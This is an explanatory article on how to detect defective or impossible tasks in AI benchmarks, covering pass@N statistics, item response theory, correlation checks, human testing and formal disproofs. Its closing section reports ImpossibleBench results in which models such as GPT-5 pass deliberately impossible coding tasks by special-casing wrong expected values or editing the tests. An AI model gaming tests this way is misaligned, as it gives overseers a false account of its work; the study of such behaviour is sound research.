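About 166 of the 290 problems were sound. If all of GPT-5's passes were on those, it solved about half of them in a single run and about 80% in 32 runs. Its gains from more runs may have shrunk partly because it was running out of problems it could pass. Epoch AI had concluded from the flattening curve that "FrontierMath isn't dead yet", since GPT-5 seemed unable to solve more than half the benchmark.

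### What the 2025 estimate got right

Epoch AI was right that GPT-5's pass@N rose more slowly than a logarithmic curve on the old benchmark. A straight extrapolation to 100% would have been badly wrong, because many of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI was also right to separate the problems that models had solved at least once from those they could solve reliably. Models had solved 57% at least once, which suggested that scores could rise a good deal if later models became more consistent. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 52.4% in one run on the same version.

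Its study also mentioned an earlier Epoch AI forecast that the best score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026, and called this believable. In the comparison OpenAI published with GPT-5.5, the highest score on the old version was still 52.4%, by GPT-5.5 Pro. On version 2, several models passed 70% before the end of June. The errors in the old version had therefore made the forecast look too optimistic, when if anything it underestimated how fast models would improve.

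The most important mistake was treating the share of problems left after subtracting the cap and a guessed error rate as a measure of difficulty. Any faulty problems that Epoch AI had not counted were included in that share, which made the models look less capable. The cap applied to the models of October 2025, so the high scores on version 2 don't show that it was wrong. Testing it would require running those models repeatedly on the corrected problems. Epoch AI has begun scoring earlier models on version 2, according to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, but a single score for each model can't show where its pass@N would level off.

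## Can the record of passes and failures reveal an impossible task?

Repeated failures can show that a task's success rate is very low, but not that it is zero. How strongly they suggest that the task is impossible depends on how many sound tasks are extremely hard, and the record provides little evidence about that. Comparing models can help, because the strongest models tend to fail most often when the answer key is wrong. But this comparison requires at least one pass, so it can't be used on unsolved tasks.

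### What 132 failures rule out

In its FrontierMath study, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems, drawn at random from the 125 that no run had solved, which made 132 failures per problem. If GPT-5 has a success rate of p on a problem and its attempts are independent, the chance of 132 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹³². That chance drops to 5% when p is about 2.2%, so the failures rule out any higher rate with 95% confidence. In general:

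> highest plausible success rate after n failures = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

The shortcut gives a limit of 2.3%. This is slightly too low, because Epoch AI picked problems that GPT-5 had already failed 32 times. The 100 new attempts alone give a limit of 3%.

None of the 1,000 new attempts at the ten problems succeeded, so GPT-5's average success rate across them is probably below 0.3%. This limit is tighter than the one for any single problem, so GPT-5 could still have a 2% chance on one of them, but not on all ten.

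The test is less informative about the other 115 unsolved problems. Even if GPT-5 were certain to solve 31 of the 125 given another 100 attempts, a random sample of ten would include none of those 31 about one time in twenty. Epoch AI concluded only that there was no "gold mine" of problems that GPT-5 could solve with 100 more chances.

A solvable problem can also go unsolved after this many attempts. In Epoch AI's example, a solution takes ten steps and GPT-5 gets each step right half the time. It then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of solving the problem on each attempt, and needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. The chance that it fails 132 times in a row is 88%. Epoch AI would still count such a problem as within reach. A model that got each step right 80% of the time would solve it in about one attempt in nine.

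These limits apply only to GPT-5 with that prompt and budget. A model with a search engine could have a much higher success rate on the same problem.

### The same failures can support opposite conclusions

To get from "the success rate is low" to "the task is probably impossible", we need to know how common impossible tasks are and how often sound tasks fail this many times. Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible and that one task has failed in all of 64 runs. Bayes' rule gives:

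> chance that the task is impossible = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × s)

Here s is the chance that a randomly chosen sound task would also fail 64 times.

If success rates among the sound tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 1), s is 1/65, or about 1.5%. The probability that the task is impossible is then about 88%.

Now suppose the success rates of sound tasks follow a beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 1. The average sound task still has a success rate of 17%, but about four in ten have a rate below 1%. All 64 runs would fail on a randomly chosen sound task about 40% of the time, so a task with 64 failures has only about a 22% chance of being impossible.

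| Failures in a row | Even spread of success rates | Many very hard sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 88% | 22% |
| 132 | 94% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 33% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 55% |

More runs barely help in the last column, because a very hard task would also produce the extra failures. Under the even spread, 64 failures give 88%, but reaching 88% in the last column would take about 750 million failures.

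The results for the other tasks can help choose between the two assumptions. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, 50 of them impossible, the even spread would leave about 57 tasks unsolved after 64 runs and produce about 7 singletons. The other distribution would leave about 230 unsolved and produce about 36 singletons, so the full record would be enough to tell the two apart.

But as with the unseen-species estimates, the record can't distinguish impossible tasks from sound ones whose success rates are too low to have produced a pass. Any estimate of the number of impossible tasks therefore depends on an assumption about how many sound tasks have success rates close to zero.

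### Patients who never relapse

Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem since the 1940s. After a successful cancer treatment, some patients relapse and others never do. When a study ends, a patient who hasn't relapsed may be cured or may simply not have relapsed yet. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, describe the usual model:

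> S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S_u(t)

S(t) is the share of all patients who haven't relapsed by time t, and 1 − p is the share who are cured. S_u(t) is the share of uncured patients who haven't relapsed by time t, and it eventually falls to zero. On a benchmark, runs correspond to time, a first pass to a relapse, and an impossible task to a cured patient.

If the study is long enough, the curve levels off at the cured share. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues illustrate this with a leukaemia trial that followed patients for up to 7.3 years. The trial counted relapse, death and failure to reach remission as events. None occurred for more than a year before the end, so the curve had a long flat stretch. When they cut off the same data at one year, the curve was still falling and they could not see where it would level off.

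Statisticians call this requirement *sufficient follow-up*. Strictly, the study has to last longer than the longest time an uncured patient could take to relapse. If it doesn't, cured and uncured patients are "observationally indistinguishable" at the end, as Mudunkotuwa and colleagues put it. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that people who judge a flat stretch by eye may overestimate the share of cured patients. Someone who sees pass@N level off on a benchmark and counts all the remaining tasks as impossible makes the equivalent mistake.

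A benchmark can never meet the strict requirement, because an AI system that solves a sound task less than 100% of the time could, by chance, fail it any number of times. According to the 2024 paper, it is also unrealistic in medicine to expect a time after which no uncured patient can relapse.

One practical rule, called RECeUS, requires only that few uncured patients remain. It divides the estimated share of uncured patients who are still free of relapse by the same share for all patients, and accepts the follow-up as sufficient if the result is below 0.05. For the task with 64 failures, the result is 1.5% ÷ 11.4%, or about 0.14, under the even spread and 40% ÷ 46%, or about 0.87, under the distribution with many very hard tasks, so the follow-up is insufficient in both cases.

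*A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) points out that RECeUS doesn't calculate how long a study would have to be. The calculation is easy for these two distributions. The even spread would need about 190 runs, and the other more than 100 billion.

Statisticians have also developed methods for studies that end too early. *Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) uses extreme value theory, which describes the far end of a distribution. Such a method could extrapolate from the tasks that took the most runs to solve, but it would have to assume that even harder tasks follow the same pattern. Extrapolating too early is risky. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a comparison of six cancer trials at two points in time, in which early estimates of average survival sometimes differed substantially from later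 ones, in no predictable direction.

Even a good estimate from a cure model applies to the group and not to any one patient. In a benchmark, the model might estimate that about 30 of 60 unsolved tasks are impossible, but it would not identify any of them.

### Code that no input can reach

Software testers face a similar problem. A *fuzzer* runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records which lines of code have run. Some lines never run, either because they need a very unusual input or because no input can reach them. Researchers have developed statistical estimates of how much code a fuzzer could eventually reach, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) evaluates how reliable these estimates are.

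Suppose one line of code runs only if a 32-bit number in the input has one particular value. A random input has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of reaching it, so there is a 79% chance that a billion random inputs would all miss it. Another line runs only if a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, which is impossible. After a billion random inputs, probably neither line will have run.

A programmer who reads the two conditions can tell the lines apart in seconds. Other cases are much harder, and no method can decide for every program whether a given line can run. Similarly, reading a benchmark task's instructions and grader can sometimes show whether the task is possible, whereas more runs would only add to the count of failures.

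### Comparing strong and weak models

So far, all failures have counted equally. But if weak models pass a task and strong ones fail it, something may be wrong with the task. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, makes this idea precise by giving each test taker an ability and each question a curve. In its four-parameter form, the curve for a question is:

> chance of a pass = c + (d − c) × σ(a × (θ − b))

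θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and a sets how steep the rise is. The lower limit, c, is roughly the chance of passing by guesswork. The upper limit, d, is the chance that an extremely strong model would pass. For a sound question d should be close to 1, while for a question with a wrong answer key it should be close to 0, because a very strong model would avoid the wrong answer.

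The table shows the curves for two invented questions with four options each, one hard and one with the wrong answer key. The average model has an ability of 0. Both questions have a = 2 and c = 0.25. The hard question has b = 1.5 and d = 1, and the one with the wrong key has b = 0 and d = 0.

| Ability of the model | Hard but sound question | Question with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26% | 22% |
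| 0 | 29% | 13% |
| 1 | 45% | 3% |
| 2 | 80% | under 1% |

The weakest models do about equally badly on impossible questions and on hard but solvable ones, so nearly all the evidence for telling the two apart comes from the strong models.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks consist of factual or mathematical questions with four options. In the other four, a model chooses the best of two or four answers to a prompt, and the answer key lists the one the benchmark's builders considered best.

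Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from questions on which better models generally did better, then fitted a curve to each question separately. Most estimates of d were almost exactly 1, so they were not very useful for ranking the questions. Land and Bikel therefore fitted every question twice more, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and compared how well the two curves matched the results. If the curve with d = 0 fitted better, they treated the question as suspect.

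The method flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those fitted. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had wrong answer keys, not counting questions on which either answer was defensible. Of all 874, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the questions the method didn't flag.

These percentages are based on GPT-5.4's judgments, which it made after reading other models' arguments for and against each key. GPT-5.4 may share the other models' mistakes, which would make the method look better than it is. Land and Bikel got almost the same ranking when they removed GPT-5.4's own answers from the data, but that doesn't rule out errors shared by all the models. They also checked the most suspicious questions by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes favored the key when either answer was defensible.

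The method also needs many models. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 questions it ranked highest had wrong answer keys. That share fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with 7, slightly worse than the 75% from counting how many models disagreed with the key. A record from six elicitation teams would therefore be too small for this method.

A large enough record of passes and failures can also help find spurious passes. One reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) matched 78% of the wrong answer keys that Land and Bikel detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmark data, or its developers may have tuned it to the benchmark. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, but either would make its passes poor evidence of ability.

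### Correlations between tasks

A simpler approach is to check whether the models that pass one task also tend to pass the others. Benchmarks usually summarise a model by its average score. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove that if this score captures everything a benchmark reveals about a model's ability, the results on any two tasks can't be negatively correlated. A task that correlates negatively with the rest, or hardly at all, is therefore suspect.

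Three related measures can help find faulty tasks. One averages a task's correlations with every other task, another compares those correlations with what chance would produce, and the third correlates the task with the total score. On a set of grade-school maths problems where earlier reviewers had marked the faulty ones, each measure found some faults that the others missed.

Truong and colleagues then used the first measure to pick the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks, and people with suitable expertise reviewed them. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the 50 had clear flaws. Because the reviewers saw only the most suspicious questions, this figure doesn't show how many flawed questions the method missed.

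One of the flawed prompts asks for a story about a tech entrepreneur and calls her a "bird", which is British and Australian slang for a woman. The prompt is supposed to test whether a model will produce a harmful stereotype. Models that missed the slang wrote harmless stories about actual birds and scored better than models that understood it.

The method can also detect faults in grading. In another question, Peter buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", even though the prices in the question have two decimal places. Someone who read only the question and its answer key would have found nothing wrong.

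Negative correlations don't prove that a task is defective. A benchmark may test several abilities, and a model good at chemistry may be poor at Thai grammar, so a sound Thai question could correlate negatively with the chemistry questions. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) propose a different measure of how well two tasks fit together. For each pair, they find the rule that best predicts one result from the other, allowing only rules in which a better result on one task never predicts a worse result on the other. They calculate how much of the variation this rule explains, make that number negative if the two results tend to move in opposite directions, and average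 over all pairs.

Hardy and colleagues tested the measure by calculating how often it ranked a randomly chosen faulty question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. It did so 91% of the time for high-school maths, 87% for grade-school maths and 86% for a mix of five academic subjects. Ordinary correlation scored 89%, 87% and 87%, so the new measure offers little improvement when results are only pass or fail. Its advantage should be greater for tasks that award partial credit. Hardy and colleagues say that the measure identifies tasks to review but not what is wrong with them.

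Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, look for the point at which models become able to do a task. They rank six models from weakest to strongest, ask each one the same question 20 times, and see where the success rate rises. If a weaker model does much better than a stronger one, they flag the question for review.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this flagged between 48% and 58% of the questions, depending on the models, whereas Land and Bikel's method flagged only 6 of 165 questions (4%) from a selected part of the same benchmark. It is unlikely that about half the questions are defective. One possible explanation is that a weak model chooses the same option every time, even when it can't work out the answer. If that option happens to be right, the record shows 20 passes.

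### When every model fails

None of these methods works directly on an unsolved task. A correlation measures whether two sets of results vary together, but if every model fails a task, its results don't vary. The formula then divides by zero, so the correlation is undefined. Hardy and colleagues' rule gives such a task a score of 0, the same as a task that every model passes.

Item response theory has the same problem. If 100 models all fail a task, a curve with an upper limit of 0 fits the results perfectly, but so does a curve for a sound task that is too difficult for all 100. Before fitting any curves, Land and Bikel therefore removed questions on which every generative model gave the same answer.

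Hu and colleagues place a question that all six models fail at the strongest model's end of the line, but only by convention, and they leave it out of their summaries of where success rates rise. In PopQA, a set of short trivia questions, 62% of the questions showed no overall rise in success from the weakest to the strongest model in one family. Asking the same models more times would give better estimates of their success rates, but it couldn't show whether a stronger model would succeed.

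These methods can still examine tasks with one or two passes, which matter most to the unseen-species estimates. But a single pass is weak evidence. If the model that passed has an above-average total score, the task correlates positively with the total and looks hard but sound. GPT-5.2, for example, passed the defective task django-14725 from memory. If no other model had passed it, the task would have looked sound, because GPT-5.2 is a strong model. The methods are therefore more likely to flag a defective task that a weak model passed by luck than one that a strong model passed from memory.

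### When models agree on a wrong answer

A record that includes the models' answers as well as whether they passed can provide evidence even about a task that no model has solved. Land and Bikel examined 27 questions on which all 108 generative models disagreed with the answer key. They judged the key wrong in 22 cases and found either answer defensible in the other 5, so none of the 27 was a sound question that was simply too hard.

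In one of them, a user asks for a Java program that determines whether a number is a power of three. The answer the benchmark marks as better describes a method in one sentence and contains no Java. The answer it marks as worse is a complete, correct program with a small error in its explanation. Many of the 27 have this fault because the benchmark they come from deliberately pairs a very short version of the better answer with a long version of the worse one.

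However, 25 of the 27 questions offered only two options, so when all 108 models rejected the key, they all chose the same answer. A model guessing at random would have had a 50% chance of matching the key. On an open-ended maths problem, 108 models could fail with 108 different answers, which would suggest a hard problem more than a wrong key. The fact that all 27 of these questions were defective therefore doesn't show that every unsolved task in FrontierMath or SWE-bench is defective too. Land and Bikel also knew that every model had rejected the key when they judged these questions, which may have made them more likely to find fault.

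Agreement among models is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers. If five models each choose at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, all five will pick the same one about one time in 81. If the answer is a 12-digit number, they will practically never agree by chance. Several models gave 281718171540 for one of FrontierMath's public examples, and that turned out to be the right answer to the problem as worded.

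Models can agree on a wrong answer even when they are unlikely to do so by chance, because they learn from much of the same text and a problem may have a tempting shortcut that misleads them all. Suppose that 5% of questions have wrong keys, and that strong models agree on a different answer for 80% of those. If they also agree on a wrong answer for 2% of the questions with correct keys, the key is wrong in about 68% of the cases where they agree on an answer that differs from it. If the questions contain deliberate traps and that 2% rises to 20%, the key is wrong in about 17% of such cases.

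GPQA's wrong options were written to mislead non-experts, and Land and Bikel think this explains why their method flagged six GPQA questions. Weaker models answered these almost at random, while stronger models settled on the same plausible wrong option, which is the pattern a wrong key would produce. For example, when asked which of four molecules has a certain kind of symmetry, the models favoured triisopropyl borate over the answer in the key. Land and Bikel treated all the GPQA keys as correct because only specialists could judge them, so some of those six keys may be wrong. They acknowledge that the models' answers alone can't distinguish a wrong key from a shared mistake.

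An answer that many models share can also reveal an ambiguous question. In one arithmetic question, James hires a carriage for three paid hours. The first costs $15 and "each hour after that is twice the cost". The answer key gives $75, counting the second and third hours at $30 each. But 107 of 134 models answered $105, doubling the price again for the third hour. Both readings are possible, so the question would still be faulty if the key were changed to $105.

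Models may also fail to agree on any answer when the key is wrong. Another question asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The correct answer is 240, but the key says 150 and 240 isn't one of the options. Models that calculate correctly can't choose their answer, so their choices may scatter as if the question were hard.

When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, a wrong key is more likely than a shared mistake if the agreement grows as models get better and includes models from different developers. The agreement is also more convincing if the models reach the answer by different methods, since a single shortcut is then less likely to explain it. If the wrong options came from earlier models' mistakes, as in two of Land and Bikel's benchmarks, agreement among weak models is very weak evidence of a wrong key.

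A broken task is easiest to identify when the most common answer has the same value as the answer key but is marked wrong. If most models answer "$7.00" and the key is "$7", the fault must be in the grader, so nobody has to decide whether the models made a mistake.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence for code

None of these four studies tried its method on code changes graded by hidden tests. The correlation methods could use such results, since they need only passes and failures. But the usual faults in software tasks would produce a weaker pattern in the results than a wrong answer key does.

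A wrong answer key reverses the normal pattern, so stronger models fail more often. But if a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, and strong and weak models are equally likely to guess it, they all pass at the same low rate, such as 10%. Land and Bikel's two curves could then fit equally well, since both can stay flat at 10%, and comparing them wouldn't flag the task.

It is also harder to tell whether failed patches agree than whether numerical answers do, because two patches with the same effect can look completely different. The test results don't show whether they agree either. In pylint-4551, every patch without a function called `get_annotation` stops with the same import error, so a patch that draws the diagram correctly would fail in the same way as one that does nothing. The error message is a useful clue to the defect, but someone has to compare it with the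 instructions to see that they never mention the function's name.

Running all the failed patches on the same inputs would be a better comparison, because it would show whether they behave alike. If most patches for django-16667 returned the date values the user had entered instead of the required `0-0-0`, their agreement would suggest that the test was too strict. But patches can also share mistakes, as Aggarwal and Hu found among patches that passed their loosened tests.

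Asking models to choose between two finished programs recovers some of the missing evidence. One of Land and Bikel's benchmarks pairs a program that passed its tests with one that failed. In one pair, the program that passed was supposed to return two numbers but returned only the second, because of a quirk in how JavaScript handles parentheses. The tests had missed the bug, and the stronger models tended to prefer the program that had failed. Comparing the original developer's fix with a failed patch could similarly help check unsolved software tasks. This check would rely on the models' judgments, however, and they might all overlook the same bug.

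## What evidence shows that a task can or cannot be solved?

Statistics can at best mark a task as suspicious. Showing whether it can be solved requires evidence about the task itself, such as a working solution or a proof that none exists.

A working solution is most useful if it shows both that the grader accepts correct work and that a solver could have found the solution from the instructions. The table ranks the usual evidence from weakest to strongest, assuming that the passing solution is correct.

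| Evidence | Can the grader be satisfied? | Are the instructions enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own reference solution passes | Yes | Unknown |
| A model passes | Yes | Only if luck and memory are unlikely |
| A person who saw only what the model sees passes | Yes | Probably |
| Several such people pass independently | Yes | Almost certainly |

A reference solution that passes the tests shows that the environment works and the tests are passable, but the instructions may still omit something a solver needs, such as the function name in pylint-4551.

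A reference solution proves more in formal mathematics, where nothing is hidden from the solver. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, the solver receives a theorem and the grader checks a proof of exactly that theorem. A reference proof therefore shows that the task can be solved as given. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) provides such proofs for its revised version of miniF2F, a set of 488 problems drawn largely from competitions. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) recommends that all benchmark builders provide them, partly because trying to write a proof helps reveal mistakes in the theorem. However, a proof can't show that the Lean theorem is equivalent to the original problem.

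### Testing tasks on people

The ARC-AGI benchmarks have the most thorough human testing. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who attempted the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. For a few of those tasks, then, the evidence that they can be solved is a single person's solution. *H-ARC* (2024) gave each of the public tasks to about ten people online, and 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. The others might also have been solved if more people had tried them.

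To test whether people could solve the tasks in *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) recruited 407 members of the public, who made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids. Of those attempts, 62% succeeded. The researchers kept a task only if at least two people had solved one or more of its test grids within two tries. About a third of the tasks had more than one test grid, so this rule alone would have let through some tasks that people had only partly solved. As a further check, two independent testers completed every task in the three evaluation sets. The evidence is weaker for the public training set, because people didn't test all of it.

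Few of these solutions can be lucky guesses, because a grid can have up to 900 cells in ten colours. The tests also showed that a flawed task can still be solvable, because people ignored wrong cells in a handful of the example grids and found the rule.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so players have to discover the goal as well as reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes tests with 486 people on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on first sight. The 2,893 recorded attempts average about seven per game, possibly because the count leaves out very short ones. Games that failed went back to their designers, who watched replays to see where players got stuck. The final benchmark has 135 games.

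When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Models would have scored about as low if most of the games had been broken, but human testing had already ruled that out.

A task that fails such a screening may still be solvable. If one person in five can complete a game, the chance that at least two of ten people will do so is only about 62%, so a rule requiring two would reject the game about 38% of the time. Benchmark builders can accept losing sound tasks this way, but an auditor can't count the rejected tasks as impossible.

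People see a picture of the game, but models receive the same information in a different format, which might cause them to fail. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that the format was not what held models back. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a scaffold built at Duke University, so the format did not prevent a solution to that game. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the scaffold, and these scores don't show why.

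Evidence about whether a task can be solved is usually much weaker for advanced tasks, because it takes more expert time to collect. Ten volunteers can each try a puzzle that takes a few minutes, but few benchmark developers could afford to have ten specialists each spend hours on every research-level mathematics problem.

### What proves that a task is impossible

To prove that a task is impossible, an auditor has to rule out every correct solution, including those nobody has tried. Sometimes this is easy. If one test requires a function to return 4 for a certain input and another requires 5 for the same input, no correct function can pass both.

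If the instructions leave something out, the auditor can look for two situations that look identical to the solver but require different answers. Ballon and colleagues found an example in Omni-MATH. The problem asks for the smallest positive whole number that doesn't appear in any problem statement at a particular 2023 competition. The answer depends on the other problems, which the solver can't see. GPT-5 still gave the right answer and the judge accepted it, so a recorded pass doesn't refute a proof that a task can't be solved.

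When the tests require a function name that the issue doesn't state, an auditor can rename the function throughout the developer's own patch. The software still works but the tests fail, which proves that the grader rejects a correct solution. This is weaker evidence that the task is impossible than two contradictory tests would be, because the auditor must also judge whether a solver could infer the name from the issue or the existing code.

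A counterexample can prove that an answer key is wrong. The key for one Omni-MATH problem omits the pair 9 and 2, which one line of arithmetic shows is a valid answer. But whether a wrong key makes the task impossible depends on the grader. GPT-5 answered that problem with a formula covering all the pairs. GPT-5 mini, told to treat the key as correct, marked the answer wrong, while Omni-Judge marked it right.

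### Theorems that are false as written

In formal mathematics, a computer can check a proof that a task cannot be solved. If a theorem is false as written, nobody can prove it, and a Lean proof of its negation establishes this.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a problem from a benchmark called ProverBench about whole numbers that satisfy x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It defines u as y − 2x and claims that the solutions are given by:

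> x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ

The numbers x = 1 and y = 4 satisfy the equation, since 1 + 16 − 1 = 16, and give u = 2. The left side of the formula is then 1 + 2√3, or about 4.46. But the powers of 2 + √3 are 1, 3.73, 13.93 and so on, so the claim is false. Whoever wrote the problem swapped x and u, and the correct left side is u + x√3. The Lean version also wrongly omits the condition that u = y − 2x.

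Other theorems become false because of Lean's conventions. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0. A theorem stating that a − b + b always equals a looks obvious but fails for a = 2 and b = 3, where the result is 3.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to find faults in Lean benchmark problems and ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. The programs produced 4,833 warnings, including 398 defects with a machine-checkable proof. Most of the 398 did not make a task impossible. In 199 cases, all in ProverBench, the file contained an unproved assumption, which can let a solver cite the result instead of proving it. Only 79 were counterexamples, which show that a statement is false, and a problem that appears in several versions counts more than once.

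The other defects included contradictory assumptions, which make a theorem trivial to prove because anything follows from a contradiction. Contradictory tests, by contrast, make a programming task impossible.

A theorem-proving model can search for either a proof or a disproof of a statement. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a system that tries to prove the negation of statements it hasn't managed to prove. *h1* (2026) instructs its model to claim a disproof only if it has a counterexample that Lean can check or a proof of the negation, and warns it that failing to prove a statement doesn't make it false.

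### Accepting either a proof or a disproof

Proving a false conjecture is impossible, but a benchmark can keep such a task solvable by also accepting disproofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) collects 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős that mathematicians had not settled by August 2026. A model passes by proving either the conjecture or its negation in Lean.

Three of the conjectures concern the number of colours needed to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a conjecture for each. At most one can be true, so at least two would be impossible tasks if the grader accepted only proofs. A false conjecture is still a fair task when the grader also accepts disproofs.

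A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures in the official run, which allowed one attempt and $300 per conjecture. It settled 5 across all of Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts, some of which had larger budgets. Two of those 5 results were disproofs.

The formal statement must still match the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, solved another Erdős problem by finding a trivial proof of a weaker version than Erdős intended.

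### Repair and rerun

If an auditor suspects a defect but can't prove that it blocks correct solutions, it may help to fix the defect, change nothing else and check whether the same model now passes.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 theorems that their programs had shown to be unprovable, and tested two small theorem-proving models on both versions. Neither model solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 of the repaired theorems and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. Each success shows that the repaired theorem can be proved and that the defect had hidden something the model could do. The remaining failures show much less, since those theorems may be too hard for these models or contain another mistake.

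Ospanov and colleagues had stronger evidence about why models failed. They repaired 16 unprovable theorems in miniF2F, whose translations into Lean had errors such as a missing pair of brackets or the wrong function, and wrote a proof of each repaired theorem. The best of five models solved 9 of the 16, and the two weakest solved 5 each. Because the proofs showed that all 16 could be solved, Ospanov and colleagues could attribute the failures to the models.

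Ammanamanchi and colleagues nevertheless list three counterexamples in each of the two revised versions of miniF2F. A theorem can't have both a valid proof and a counterexample, so either the two teams checked different files or one of the results is wrong.

Unless the original task was provably impossible, a pass after the repair could be due to chance. A model that solves the original task 20% of the time has a 20% chance of passing a single rerun even if the repair made no difference. The auditor should therefore run the model several times on both versions. Regrading saved answers avoids this problem because only the grader has changed. Epoch AI used this method for one of the FrontierMath problems. But regrading can't help if the instructions were at fault, because the model might have answered a clearer question differently.

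Repairs can also lower scores. Some theorems in the original miniF2F were much easier than the competition problems they came from. The best model solved 73 of the 81 most simplified ones, but only 55 after Ospanov and colleagues restored what was missing. Its score on the whole test set fell from 82.0% to 74.2%, even though the same revision made 13 impossible test problems solvable. An auditor has to compare results task by task to see the effect of the repairs.

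CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published papers, shows why it matters to change only one thing at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the builders' own scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. After the researcher Nicholas Carlini pointed out problems with the grading, the builders found errors in nine tasks and corrected the scores by hand. They then declared the benchmark solved on its results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*. The rise from 42% to 78% came from the scaffold, so only the later corrections are evidence of defects.

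CORE-Bench's builders ran each task three times and used the results to calculate a 95% prediction interval, the range of answers accepted as correct. Such an interval excludes about one correct result in twenty by design, and three runs may not show how much a result varies.

### Using AI models as reviewers

AI agents can gather much of this evidence. They can search a project's code for a hidden name, run a renamed version of the developer's patch, test small numbers as counterexamples, or try to prove the negation. Anyone can check the result without trusting the agent.

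AI models' opinions about whether a task contains errors are less reliable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six types of error in 92 problems whose errors they already knew. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. An auditor who accepted all its reports would greatly overestimate the number of defective tasks.

AI judges can also be too lenient. Ospanov and colleagues used an AI judge to check a system's translations of the miniF2F test problems into Lean. The judge accepted translations for 97.5% of the problems, but human experts accepted 62.7%.

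An AI judge can give inconsistent verdicts on equivalent statements. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examines ten pairs of Lean statements in which GPT-5.2 accepted one statement and rejected the other. Claude Opus 5.5 agents proved in Lean that the two statements were equivalent in nine of the pairs, and a fixed program checked the proofs, so the result didn't depend on another model's judgment. In one pair, the statements were identical word for word, but GPT-5.2 scored one 10 and the other 2.

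A model may be especially unreliable when it reviews a task that it has failed, because it may repeat its mistake and conclude that a correct answer key is wrong. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. Using a different model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Hiding from the reviewer which answer is the key may also help, but the safest rule is to reject a key only when the reviewer provides evidence that others can check.

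Models can also fail to detect that a task is impossible. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents helped write part of statistical theory in Lean. Three false statements survived several rounds of AI checking. The agent kept leaving gaps in its proofs and suggesting ever larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends treating repeated failure as a reason to recheck the statement as well as the proof.

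### Tasks made impossible on purpose

Researchers can measure spurious passes directly by including tasks that no correct solution can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) does this by altering the tests of existing programming tasks. Its "one-off" version makes one expected value wrong, and its "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

GPT-5 passed 54.0% of the conflicting tasks based on SWE-bench. More capable models generally passed more, although newer Claude models passed fewer than an older one. A model can pass a one-off task by adding a special case that returns the wrong value the test expects, but to pass a conflicting task it has to do something stranger, such as edit the tests.

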